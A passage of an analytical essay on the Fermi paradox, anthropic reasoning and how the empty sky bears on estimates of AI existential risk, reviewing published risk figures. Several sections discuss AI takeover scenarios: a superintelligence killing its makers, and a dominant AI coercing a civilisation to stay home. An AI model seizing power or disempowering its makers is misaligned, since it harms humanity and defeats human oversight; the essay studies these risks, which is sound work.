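The next table is again for the person who thinks that *f* is either 0.9 or 0.09. It assumes that a third of expansions are misaligned, and that the outcomes without expansion occur in the same proportions as in the quiet world of the worked example.

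| | Before applying SIA | After applying SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned expansion | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Aligned expansion | 33.0% | 10.9% |
| Quiet AI failure | 10.1% | 16.7% |
| Catastrophe without AI | 20.2% | 33.5% |
| Quiet survival | 20.2% | 33.5% |
| **Total AI risk** | 26.6% | 22.2% |
| **Overall existential risk** | 46.8% | 55.6% |

SIA makes every outcome without expansion more likely, including quiet survival. Olson and Ord allow that a low chance of expansion could have harmless causes. Total AI risk falls here because AI causes a fifth of the outcomes without expansion but accounts for a third of the expansions. If AI caused half of the outcomes without expansion, total AI risk would rise from about 42% to 47%. In general, SIA raises total AI risk when AI accounts for a larger share of the outcomes without expansion than of the expansions. It raises overall risk when catastrophes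 of all kinds make up a larger share of the outcomes without expansion than misaligned AI does of the expansions.

These rules assume that the shares are the same whatever *f* is. That assumption fails in the earlier example of fast and slow AI progress, where 90% of civilisations expand in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. SIA makes the slow world nine times as likely as the fast one, and misaligned AI's share of all expansion falls from 74% to 50%.

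### A model with a limit on the late filter

Cook lets eight quantities vary, including the number and difficulty of evolution's hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, the speed of expansion and *f*. As before, applying SIA means dividing the prior for *f* by *f*. This lowers the average chance of expansion from about 52% to about 24%. The effect is moderate because Cook's prior favours high values of *f* and excludes any below 1%.

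In a simulation of a million randomly drawn worlds, the one that best predicted humanity's observations had a stronger filter, with only about 2.5% of human-stage civilisations expanding. Even so, roughly 7,000 of these expanding civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22% of space. We would probably not see any of them for another 1.5 billion years.

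This is a late filter, since it stops 39 civilisations out of 40, but it is far weaker than one that lets through only one in 10²⁰. A world without expanders can't appear in these results because the prior excludes it. Cook's numbers therefore describe how SIA affects someone who is already sure that at least one civilisation in a hundred expands, and can't be used to decide how much weight to give the quiet-world hypothesis.

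The self-indication assumption (SIA) can make us expect many expanding civilisations while lowering our estimate of humanity's chance of becoming one. Cook puts the probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe below 0.1%, whether the prior is optimistic or pessimistic about how easily life evolves. This agrees with Lukas Finnveden's 2019 finding that SIA supports the existence of other expanding civilisations in the region humanity could one day reach.

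SSA gives very different answers. If the reference class contains only people in civilisations that have not yet expanded, Cook puts the probability that humanity is alone at between 64% and 92%, depending on the prior. These figures partly reflect doubts about whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can, most civilisations should appear much later than humanity did, unless expanders fill the universe first and stop later civilisations from arising. Humanity's early appearance would then be evidence for expanders.

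With this narrow reference class, SSA doesn't favour a hypothesis merely because it contains more civilisations like ours. It therefore changes estimates of AI risk about as little as a high *r* does, when rare life can explain the silence.

If the reference class includes everyone who will ever live in an expanding civilisation, people at humanity's stage are a tiny minority in any universe where expanders create enormous populations. SSA therefore counts heavily against such a universe. It counts less against a misaligned AI that fills its galaxy with factories and creates no observers. SSA with this reference class can thus raise the probability of misaligned expansion relative to aligned expansion, which the silence alone can't do. SSA also counts against quiet survival if a civilisation that stays at home lasts long enough to have a very large population.

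### If we might be living in a simulation

Another implication of SIA undermines the case for a late filter. Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, points out that Grace's argument assumes that people in our position exist only on planets whose civilisations have not yet expanded into space. An advanced civilisation might also create such people inside computers, for example to study its own history.

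This builds on Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, advanced civilisations almost never choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. SIA strongly favours the third, because far more people would have experiences like ours if it were true.

Bostrom estimated that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could run 10²⁹ simulated human lives per second. Cook calculates that a civilisation controlling it would need to use only one part in 10¹⁷ of its resources for one second to simulate as many people as are likely to live before humanity expands. Xu considers a case where expanding civilisations produce a trillion times as many simulated people per galaxy as there would be real people if civilisations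 were common but never expanded. In that case, SIA favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one.

The number of simulated people is highest when expanding civilisations are common enough to use most of the universe's resources, which takes about one in each region that a civilisation could reach. Beyond that, it makes little difference whether a few civilisations arise and most expand, or many arise and few expand. SIA therefore counts heavily against a filter that stops practically every civilisation, but hardly counts for or against a weaker one.

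Cook's model gives the same result in the simple case where each expander runs a fixed number of simulations of its own past. The number of simulated people in our position is then proportional to *f* times the number of real civilisations in our position. SIA had divided the prior for *f* by *f*, and the extra factor of *f* cancels that division.

Xu argues that even a small chance that simulations like these are possible and that simulated people are conscious would outweigh everything else, because there would be so many simulated people. It would be inconsistent to accept this kind of reasoning about the filter but reject it about simulations.

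However, the reply doesn't make the future look safe for everyone. If we are in a simulation, the empty sky is part of it and may be little evidence of what happens to real civilisations. Our own future would depend on how long the simulation runs. If we instead ask what SIA implies for people who are not in a simulation, Grace's argument still applies in full, because there are more such people if many civilisations arise and few expand.

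The next table applies each rule to the worked example. The row for SIA with simulations gives the risks for a real civilisation at humanity's stage, because the simulators' own history would have taken place in such a civilisation.

| Rule | Total AI risk | Overall existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the silence | 29.5% | 41% |
| Silence counts but existence doesn't, with *r* = 0.38 | 28.8% | 42.4% |
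| SSA, only people in civilisations that have not expanded | Roughly the same | Roughly the same |
| SSA, all observers | 20% or more | 60% or more |
| SIA, ignoring simulations | 20% | 60% |
| SIA, if expanders run many simulations | 30% | 40% |

SIA can lower the estimate of total AI risk by nearly ten percentage points or raise it slightly, depending on whether we include simulations. Those who use SIA to argue for a late filter need a reason to leave simulations out, and SIA itself doesn't support the assumption that we are not in one.

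### Deciding without choosing a probability

Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, and prefer something closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory. Cook also prefers an approach of this kind, in which you ask which decision would have the best results if everyone in your position made it, instead of working out the probability of being in one world or another.

Suppose you want to do as much total good as possible, and the good you can do is proportional to the resources your civilisation eventually controls. A late filter means that more civilisations face your decision, but a smaller fraction of them will ever control much. Cook weights each world by the product of its prior probability, the number of civilisations in our position that will expand, and the volume each will occupy. The smaller fraction that expand cancels out the larger number of civilisations, so a late filter gets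 no extra weight. In Cook's example of a highly decision-relevant world, about 90% of civilisations like ours expand.

A person with these values should therefore act on roughly the chance of expansion they believed in before considering their own existence, and SIA gives them no new reason to worry less about misaligned expansion. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today has just as much at stake in a civilisation that will never leave its planet, so the large number of such civilisations still gives them a reason to prepare for a quiet catastrophe.

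## What would keep every civilisation quiet: AI collapse, misuse, other disasters or a choice to stay home

In the worked example, humanity in a quiet world has a 20% chance of quiet AI failure, a 40% chance of catastrophe without AI and a 40% chance of quiet survival. These figures are only illustrative, but whether the silence should raise or lower someone's estimate of AI risk depends on figures like them. Nobody has watched another civilisation end, so we have no records from which to make better estimates. But we can ask which causes could keep a whole universe quiet.

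### What a cause has to achieve

Hanson's arithmetic implies that a late filter has to stop virtually every civilisation at humanity's stage. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) thought asteroids and supervolcanoes were unlikely candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to avoid such disasters and could go on to colonise the universe. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

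*The Great Filter isn't magic either* argues that for nuclear war to be the filter, it would have to stop about 99.999% of civilisations, and even then ten in every million would get through. Several causes could make up the filter, but together they must stop almost every civilisation.

They must also leave nothing else that expands, whether an AI, self-replicating probes or survivors who rebuild and try again. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a filter that acts only after civilisations have self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox, because the probes can keep spreading whatever happens to their makers.

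### AI that kills its makers and then fails

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, described two ways AI might end a civilisation. In the first, rival groups build AI into their weapons before it is superintelligent. Machines would then make military decisions so fast that a conflict could escalate into a nuclear war, which would destroy the AI as well as its makers. In the second, a superintelligent AI that no longer needs its makers might kill them to save energy and space, perhaps by releasing a deadly virus.

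A species living on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them, but Garrett expects AI to arrive before a species spreads that far, so he estimates that a radio-using civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, about one such civilisation appears in the galaxy every century, so only one or two exist at any time. Radio searches could easily have missed so few.

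The same figures make it look much harder for a filter to keep the galaxy quiet. One civilisation per century adds up to 100 million over the galaxy's ten billion years, or about half as many if evolution always takes as long as it did on Earth. If only one in a million had escaped the filter, 50 to 100 civilisations would have had a chance to fill the galaxy.

The virus scenario doesn't produce silence either, because a virus kills the makers and leaves the machines running. Garrett says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further support for a filter, but he doesn't explain why a superintelligence that had just defeated its makers would perish soon afterwards. The war scenario does explain this, provided the war always comes while the AI still depends on its makers' power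 stations and factories.

Garrett's comparison of AI with space travel has a related problem. He contrasts the speed of AI development with the difficulty of building settlements where living creatures can survive, but an AI needs machines that can work and repair themselves in space, not air, food or a stable society on Mars. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for the breakthroughs that spaceflight requires.

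A few people have suggested how an AI might fail after killing its makers. In the discussion of *The Fermi paradox implies domination*, one commenter noted that advanced AIs also face existential risks and might destroy themselves through internal conflicts or technological accidents. A commenter on *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* imagined an AI that learns its makers' skills well enough to destroy them but still makes things up in unfamiliar situations and eventually makes a fatal mistake, though the commenter called this pure speculation. To explain the silence, the AIs of practically all civilisations would have to fall within a narrow range of ability, able to exterminate a technological species but unable to keep themselves going.

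An AI might have no wish to spread through space. Martin Rees and Mario Livio argued in 2024 that machines would not be subject to natural selection, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist. Craig Walton, the Earth scientist who wrote *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, replied that selection requires only copying, errors and unequal success among the copies. Machines that copied themselves from local materials would start to differ, and signals between the stars would be too slow to keep them identical. This reply assumes that the machines are already copying themselves, and Walton accepts that an AI could avoid evolving by never expanding. But he adds that people could soon build simple self-copying robots that aren't intelligent enough to decide against expansion, and that one batch might be enough to start it.

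If AI nevertheless destroys both its makers and itself almost everywhere, evidence for a quiet world raises the estimates of both total AI risk and overall existential risk.

Garrett has since proposed something quite different. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, suggests that civilisations may be abundant and long-lived but soon abandon any technology that humans could recognise. He calculates how long a civilisation stays detectable as

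*τ* = ln(*K*max / *K*min) / *α*

where *α* is the rate at which its technology grows, and *K*min and *K*max are the lowest and highest levels of technology that our instruments can detect. If the highest level is a million times the lowest, a civilisation whose technology doubles every five years stays detectable for about 100 years. If its technology doubles every eight months, the period shrinks to less than 20 years. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and contrasts it with self-destruction.

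The model best explains the absence of radio signals. In *SETI's blind spot* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Garrett concedes that huge structures may outlast their builders and that waste heat should be detectable whatever technology produces it. To stay hidden, his transcendent civilisations would therefore also have to avoid using energy on a very large scale. The model also leaves open whether the makers survive, because Garrett allows that a machine civilisation might continue after its makers lose control of it. An undetectable civilisation could therefore be one whose makers survived or one where AI ended in disaster for them.

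### Misuse, war and second attempts

If people wipe themselves out by using AI as a weapon before it can operate without them, the AI is unlikely to survive either. Misuse therefore explains the absence of expanding machines better than misalignment does. But misuse would not reliably destroy every civilisation, because whether anyone starts a war or releases a pathogen depends on politics, individual motives and luck.

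Bailey looked for a human-made danger that might be reliable enough to be the filter. He set climate change aside because it is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. He thought nuclear war was an unlikely filter because humanity has survived the threat so far and governments can control the rare expertise and materials that nuclear weapons require. That left newer technologies that are harder to control, above all AI.

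One of these steps is weak by Bailey's own standards. Earlier in the paper, he explains that people can only look back on a history they survived, so past dangers look smaller than they were. The same bias applies to the Cold War, though less strongly, because a nuclear war might have left many people alive to remember it.

The point about expertise suggests how misuse could reliably destroy civilisations. If AI supplied the skill needed to make an equally destructive weapon from common materials, nearly every civilisation would eventually contain somebody able and willing to use it. This would fit Bostrom's description of a technology that almost always leads to disaster. A civilisation might still protect itself by restricting access or using AI for defence, so misuse could be the filter only if hardly any succeeded at either.

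Bailey worries more about misalignment. He compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species and notes that the Neanderthals died out after they met modern humans. He also suggests that the filter might be an alien AI that travels through space destroying any biological competitors that reveal themselves. Such a filter would be unusually reliable because a single cause would operate everywhere. But the AI would itself be a successor expanding through space, so it would have to patrol the galaxy without visibly using any of its resources. Making AI on Earth safer would not protect humanity from it.

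Even a terrible war may only delay expansion. Bostrom notes that many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so their inhabitants could have failed a thousand times and still arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. In the blog post *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson expects the Earth to remain habitable for about another 1.5 billion years, and thinks that evolution has probably not had to pass any of its very improbable steps in the past half billion years. A disaster that killed most animals would therefore undo none of those steps. Complex cells and sexual reproduction would probably survive, and something as capable as humans could evolve again.

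A late filter is much harder to sustain if a planet can produce another technological species after one destroys itself. Suppose each new species takes 100 million years to appear and has a 99% chance of destroying itself. Over 1.5 billion years, the planet would get 16 attempts, counting the first, and the chance that at least one species survives would be about 15%.

Recovery isn't guaranteed. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) allows that a catastrophe could destroy so much infrastructure, knowledge and material that large-scale technology never returns. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, 200 times each. In its model, a civilisation collapses when its resources run out or a random hazard strikes. It loses some of its technology, lies dormant for a time and restarts with some of its original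 resources. In seven of the futures, the civilisation collapsed in every run, but even the least active civilisation was active 38% of the time.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that astronomers may see nothing because civilisations are active only intermittently. That could explain missed radio signals, but a civilisation that is active 38% of the time could still expand unless each active period is too short. The active periods might well be too short in the least active future, where a civilisation typically runs for 240 years before its first collapse, then alternates between 100 dormant years and 24 active ones. Each collapse destroys four fifths of its technology, which soon settles below a fifth of its starting level. Such a civilisation would survive indefinitely without reaching the stars.

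This is a possible trap, but Blanco and colleagues chose the numbers to fit imagined scenarios rather than estimating them from data. To explain the silence, the trap would also have to hold almost everywhere for hundreds of millions of years. If AI-assisted war led into the trap, that would add to both total AI risk and overall risk.

Hanson's argument shouldn't reassure anyone about human extinction. If an engineered disease kills every human and the descendants of some other mammal build starships 100 million years later, distant astronomers will notice only a delay. The silence is therefore very weak evidence about disasters that kill a species but leave other animals alive. Someone who fears such a disaster has to estimate its probability from what they know about diseases, weapons and governments.

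### Disasters without AI

Bailey cites a 2019 estimate that the chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below one in 14,000 per year and probably below one in 87,000. Over 200 years, even the higher figure gives a risk of only 1.4%. Natural extinction is therefore far too rare to stop almost every civilisation in the time it takes to get from radio to interstellar probes.

Bostrom's list of other dangers includes engineered diseases, high-energy physics experiments and weapons based on nanotechnology. An experiment that destroyed the planet would be an excellent filter if it were possible, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere and it would destroy machines along with their makers. But every civilisation would have to run the experiment before it sent out probes, and nobody has identified an experiment that would destroy a planet.

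Bostrom also observes that people thought of many of these dangers only recently, so there are probably others that nobody has thought of yet. We can suppose that an unknown danger stops nearly every civilisation, because there are no details to check this against. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from running industry in space with machines that need little human help. If that is typical, then to explain the silence, an unknown disaster must nearly always happen within a couple of centuries of a civilisation reaching our stage. Civilisations would have advanced AI for much of this time, and many disasters would probably involve it, so the distinction between AI risk and other risk may not mean much for a danger nobody has identified.

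Dougan's proposal that intelligent species dwindle away once they control their reproduction has the opposite problem, because the decline would be so slow. A population of eight billion that halved every 50 years would take about 1,650 years to disappear. During that time, any group that kept having large families could reverse the decline, and the species' machines would have centuries to improve. Dougan expects the machines to stop when their makers die out because they will never become conscious, and treats the absence of machine colonies as evidence that they never do, but a probe doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself.

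A filter made up of disasters without AI would raise overall existential risk but lower total AI risk.

### Choosing to stay at home

A civilisation that survives but stays home adds to neither total. People who think this is a likely explanation for the silence have the most reason to find the silence reassuring. But it is hard to see why every civilisation would choose to stay home. Bostrom notes that a civilisation content with its own planet might change its mind after 100 or 50,000 years, and that just one that wanted to expand could fill the galaxy.

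Ivliev adds that expansion could take very little energy. He calculates that sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Sunlight delivers that much energy to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in about nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach every star within about 100 light-years and keep copies of its knowledge safe from any disaster at home. Even if most civilisations saw no point in this, a few would probably do it.

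Ivliev was responding partly to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations will increasingly leave important decisions to AI. Popov thinks a rational AI would see little reason to colonise the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that such an AI would have little reason to build an empire, but thinks it would still want backups. An agent's goals determine what is rational for it, and civilisations are unlikely to all have the same goals.

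However, Ivliev also expects successful civilisations to expand quietly, using small, low-energy probes that copy themselves only within strict limits. His own argument about differing goals counts against this. If civilisations vary too much for all of them to refuse backups, at least one would presumably want more than backups. A single civilisation that preferred to capture a galaxy's starlight would be visible from far away.

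If all expansion were quiet, the silence would be poor evidence about AI. A misaligned AI could kill its makers and send out the same small probes that a friendly one would, and astronomers would see nothing in either case. Ivliev nevertheless infers that no old civilisation within reach of the solar system developed self-sufficient industry in space, since otherwise some of its probes should be here. But he also calls searches for such objects underdeveloped, which makes the inference rather weak. He places the filter before self-sufficient space industry and suggests it combines the problems of aligning AI, governing technology and sustaining industry beyond the home planet, which leaves open how much of the danger comes from AI.

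If travel between the stars is impossible, every civilisation would stay home whatever it chose. But Bostrom is very reluctant to call a technology permanently infeasible unless it conflicts with a hard physical limit. In the discussion of *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, one participant proposed that space might be too hostile even for AIs, and another replied that he would no longer be afraid of an AI that couldn't colonise space. However, an AI confined to the solar system could still take over the Earth, so this explanation left both totals unchanged in the earlier table.

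### An AI that rules its makers and keeps them at home

*The Fermi paradox implies domination* makes the strongest case that AI itself keeps civilisations at home. It argues that any civilisation needs enormous computing power before it can build large-scale industry in space, and will first use that power to create artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work) because AGI is profitable much sooner. Since humans would be very unlikely to restrain themselves for long, the paper concludes that an AI powerful enough to control an entire civilisation probably restrains them.

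Such an AI could eradicate its makers, persuade them to stay at home or force them to. The author considers persuasion the least likely, because the AI would have to convince everyone forever. He considers coercion more likely than eradication because any AI that thought expansion dangerous, immoral or destabilising could resort to it. He infers that the silence is evidence against futures in which AI simply helps people to pursue their own ambitions. He thinks more realistic alignment work might try to make the coercion humane and predictable.

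A dominant AI could explain how one civilisation keeps the same policy for billions of years, which human politics would struggle to do. But it doesn't explain why AIs built by different species on different planets would all adopt that policy. One commenter objected that we don't see any large AI civilisations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question. A reply pointed out that if AIs don't dominate, both they and their makers must hold back, whereas a dominant AI can hold back for both. That simplifies the explanation, but the AIs on different planets must still all adopt the same policy. The post also gives little weight to the possibility that humanity is first, although life may well be rare enough for that to be true.

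Hanson considered a similar outcome without AI in *Two Types of Future Filters*. A world government might forbid expansion because distant colonies would escape its control and could eventually become more powerful than it. He found it hard to imagine such a ban lasting as long as a civilisation able to reach other stars would. But he didn't think it obviously less likely than a disaster that ends all life on Earth, and concluded that too much coordination was about as worrying as too little. AI might help such a government last, since an AI could monitor everyone and wouldn't age.

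The classification is difficult when life under the AI is good. Suppose the AI keeps its makers healthy, safe and content but never lets them settle another star system. Almost all the resources they could have used lie beyond their home system, so the AI's rule might be an existential catastrophe even if life under it were pleasant. But a free people who chose to stay at home forever would give up the same resources. Anyone who considers that free people's future a success can't condemn the AI's rule merely because it prevents expansion.

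A civilisation whose AI forbids it to leave home has lost the ability to decide for itself. Voluntary restraint is an unreliable explanation of the silence because a free people can change their minds. An AI's ban is a more reliable explanation only if nobody can ever lift it, so the better the ban explains the silence, the stronger the case for calling it a catastrophe. If the makers asked for the ban and can repeal it, they have lost much less, but the ban is then no more reliable an explanation than any other choice to stay at home.

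It is misuse if people use AI to impose a permanent tyranny, and misalignment if an AI seizes power against its makers' intentions. Each adds to total AI risk and overall risk only when the outcome is bad enough to be a catastrophe.

This judgement can determine whether the silence lowers or raises estimates of AI risk, even among people who agree about what will happen. Suppose half of the quiet survival in the worked example, or 20 percentage points, consists of life under an AI's permanent rule. When *r* is 0.01, the silence lowers estimated total AI risk from 29.5% to 21.6% if that life counts as survival, but raises it from 30.5% to 38.4% if it counts as catastrophe. Estimated overall existential risk ends at 57% in the first case and 74% in the second.

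### How far the shares are guesswork

A danger can explain little of the silence and still end a large share of civilisations. Suppose 10²⁰ civilisations reach humanity's stage, misuse of AI ends nine tenths of them, and all but one of the rest choose to stay at home. Misuse cuts the number that could become visible to 10¹⁹, and the choice to stay at home cuts it from there to one. That choice therefore explains nearly all of the silence, even though each civilisation has a 90% chance of being ended by misuse.

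Natural disasters can explain only a small share of the silence, and collapses that civilisations recover from can't explain permanent silence. But the evidence does little to distinguish between self-destroying AI, a universal wish to stay at home and some technology nobody has imagined. The question is open enough that Garrett argued in 2024 that rapid progress in AI destroys civilisations within a couple of centuries, and a year later that it could make them undetectable while they last for aeons.

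Each remaining explanation seems improbable, and its share depends on how its probability compares with the others. Suppose that, before considering the silence, someone gives a 0.3% probability to starflight being impossible, 0.1% to an undiscovered technology that always destroys civilisations before AI can, and 0.1% to AI that always destroys both its makers and itself. If starflight is impossible, they put the risk from AI at 30%, as in the worked example's ordinary world. Their estimate of total AI risk in a quiet world is then 38%.

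If this person raises the probability of self-destroying AI from 0.1% to 1%, total AI risk in a quiet world becomes 78%. If they instead raise the probability of the undiscovered technology to 1%, total AI risk falls to 14%. Compared with their starting estimate of 30%, the silence should make them more worried about AI in the first case and less worried in the second. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell 0.1% from 1% for either possibility.

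## How published risk figures have treated the Fermi evidence

Many people have published estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They have mostly reasoned about what engineers might build, what goals the resulting systems might have and whether anyone could stop them. Some of this work mentions aliens, but usually not as evidence about the risk.

### Figures that stop at the Earth

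In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that he attributed about ten percentage points of this widely quoted figure to unaligned AI. His main worry about AI was a system that seizes control of the future. He offered his numbers as rough guesses at the size of each danger. An interview page from the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, describes the one in six as the chance that humanity's long-term future is extinguished this century, an outcome that includes more than human extinction.

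Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI covered a narrower subject and a shorter period. According to *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Carlsmith estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070 and later raised this to about 10%. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps: people become able to build the relevant kind of AI; they have strong incentives to do so; aligned systems prove harder to build than misaligned ones; some of the systems seek power in harmful ways; they permanently disempower roughly all of humanity; and this amounts to an existential catastrophe.

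All six steps take place on Earth, so an AI that takes power and stays there counts as much as one that goes on to fill the galaxy. The 5% estimate therefore doesn't separate out the risk of misaligned expansion, the part that the absence of visible aliens bears on directly. Ord's 10% estimate has the same limitation.

Katja Grace published a guess of her own two years after Carlsmith's report. Grace, in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk from 2023, asked how much of the world's future thinking would serve bad goals. She supposed that 28% of AI thinking would happen in systems with goals of their own, and that these systems would control half of that thinking. They would also capture 20% of the thinking done by other AI systems. If half of their goals were bad, the share of thinking that served bad goals would be

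(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

This 14% is an average over many possible futures, so it isn't yet a probability of disaster. Grace also modelled how the share might vary, and found that more thinking served bad goals than good ones in 27% of futures. She then lowered this figure to about 18%, partly because AIs with different bad goals would get in one another's way and humans might keep most of the money and property. Her overall figure on the morning of the talk was 19%, and she warned that it might change the next day. She was mainly concerned with AI taking control of the long-term future, whether or not it killed everybody.

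### Whether Ord or Grace joined the two subjects

Ord and Grace had both worked on the Fermi question before they published these figures. In a 2018 paper, Ord, Sandberg and Drexler concluded that the absence of visible aliens is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct. Anyone who accepts that conclusion can leave this evidence out of an estimate of AI risk and expect to lose little accuracy.

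Ord came closer to connecting the Fermi evidence with existential risk in 2022, when he and Olson made a claim about SIA and existential risk. But that claim concerns risk in general, and SIA makes expansion by misaligned AI less likely. Correcting Ord's 10% figure would therefore require knowing how much of it involves such expansion.

Grace had made the connection in words long before 2023. Her thesis, whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, used the Great Filter to argue that people underestimate the risk of human extinction. Her later draft list of views about the world includes the claim that humanity is inside a Great Filter that is unlikely to be AI.

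Neither idea enters the calculation in the talk. Grace worked from guesses about AI agents and their goals, which would give the same number even if astronomers had found many alien civilizations. The talk was about a takeover by AI, while her thesis was about extinction from any cause, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If the filter lies ahead and is something other than AI, it could raise the risk of extinction and lower the risk of an AI takeover.

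### A method from the Fermi paper

One estimate of AI risk draws directly on the Fermi literature. Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a 2022 contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15%, assuming somebody builds artificial general intelligence, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to make it change direction. Bates argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

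Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps and asked people interested in AI risk how likely each one was. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table gives their average answers. Each answer is conditional on AGI existing and on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
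| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six multiplied together** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
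| **Answer when asked for the risk outright** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step excludes misuse from the total. The average answers of all respondents imply a 27% chance that events get past the first two steps and somebody then gives the AGI a catastrophic task. Not every such attempt would succeed, but the excluded risk could be as large as the risk the survey measures. A catastrophe caused by misuse might also leave nothing visible in space.

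Bates then used the method that Sandberg and his co-authors had applied to other researchers' guesses about the Drake equation. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Low results are common because one small answer makes the whole product small, and no later step can raise it. For example, four answers of 60%, followed by one of 10% and one of 100%, give a product of about 1.3%.

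The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the 5,000 results, found by multiplying them all together and taking the 5,000th root. A few very small results can pull it down a long way. The chance of catastrophe is instead the ordinary average. If you think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, your chance of catastrophe is 25.5%. The geometric mean is about 7%, and you would lose money on average by betting at those odds.

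Random sampling doesn't lower the ordinary average. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, which for this survey is 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that the ordinary average stays near the Future Fund's estimate, and asks readers to look at the whole spread of results instead of any single number.

The spread mattered in the original paper because the probability that the galaxy is empty can't be worked out from the average number of civilisations. In Bates's calculation, each draw is already a probability of catastrophe, so the average of the draws is the overall probability of catastrophe.

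The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. Bates found that the answers about whether people could contain a misaligned AI were a major factor in whether a result was safe or dangerous, and inferred that research on containment would be especially informative. Bates also warns that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated. Someone who expects alignment to be hard may also expect containment to be hard. If the answers rise and fall together, the average of the products is higher than the product of the averages, so treating the steps as independent understates the risk.

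Bates used the Fermi paper's statistics but not its observation that the sky looks empty. Adding that observation would have barely changed which of the 5,000 results looked plausible, because an empty sky is about equally strong evidence against expanding machines and expanding people. Using the empty sky to lower a figure like Bates's requires explaining why misaligned AIs would be more visible than people, or why the outcomes without expansion contain so little AI risk.

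### Aliens in the case for near-certain doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a far more alarming claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have been accused of doing work that will destroy the world, say in their reply that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. Its title is a conditional prediction, not a percentage, so it can't be compared directly with Ord's or Carlsmith's figures. Someone who expected governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence could accept the prediction and still think the overall risk is moderate.

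In the book's story of how the world might end, a superintelligence uses whole stars and boils the oceans as coolant. On the book's website, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* defends this as Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess about what is physically possible. They think the consequences of a rogue superintelligence would very probably extend beyond one planet. The AI in their story also meets aliens, hundreds of millions of years from now. They cite Hanson's later model of expanding civilisations as further reading, and say the universe may contain several species capable of civilisation, perhaps very far apart.

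They draw no conclusion about risk from this, although their view limits how common civilisations can be. They accept almost without qualification that a misaligned AI would expand. If most human-stage civilisations build such an AI, the chance *m* of misaligned expansion is close to one, and the formula *N* × *p* × *m* allows only about one civilisation among the 10²² stars in view. Anyone who holds this view must therefore think that civilisations are very rare, that they expand too fast to be seen before they arrive, or that most of them never build superintelligence. The great distances mentioned on the book's website fit the first two possibilities.

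In a more detailed discussion elsewhere, Soares takes humanity's apparently early arrival as weak to moderate evidence that there are aliens for humanity to meet one day, the nearest probably more than 100 million light-years away. If intelligent life is very rare, he argues, humanity could have appeared at any time when the universe's chemistry allowed it. If intelligent life is fairly common and tends to expand, expanding species will soon occupy everything, so any new species has to appear early. Humanity seems to be early, having appeared perhaps 100 million to ten billion years after it first could have.

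Soares also guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Estimates of AI risk for other civilisations are unusual, and he calls his numbers rough and unstable. He is much more pessimistic about humanity, since other species might be cleverer, better coordinated or under less pressure to hurry. A species with a single hive mind, for example, would have no rivals to race.

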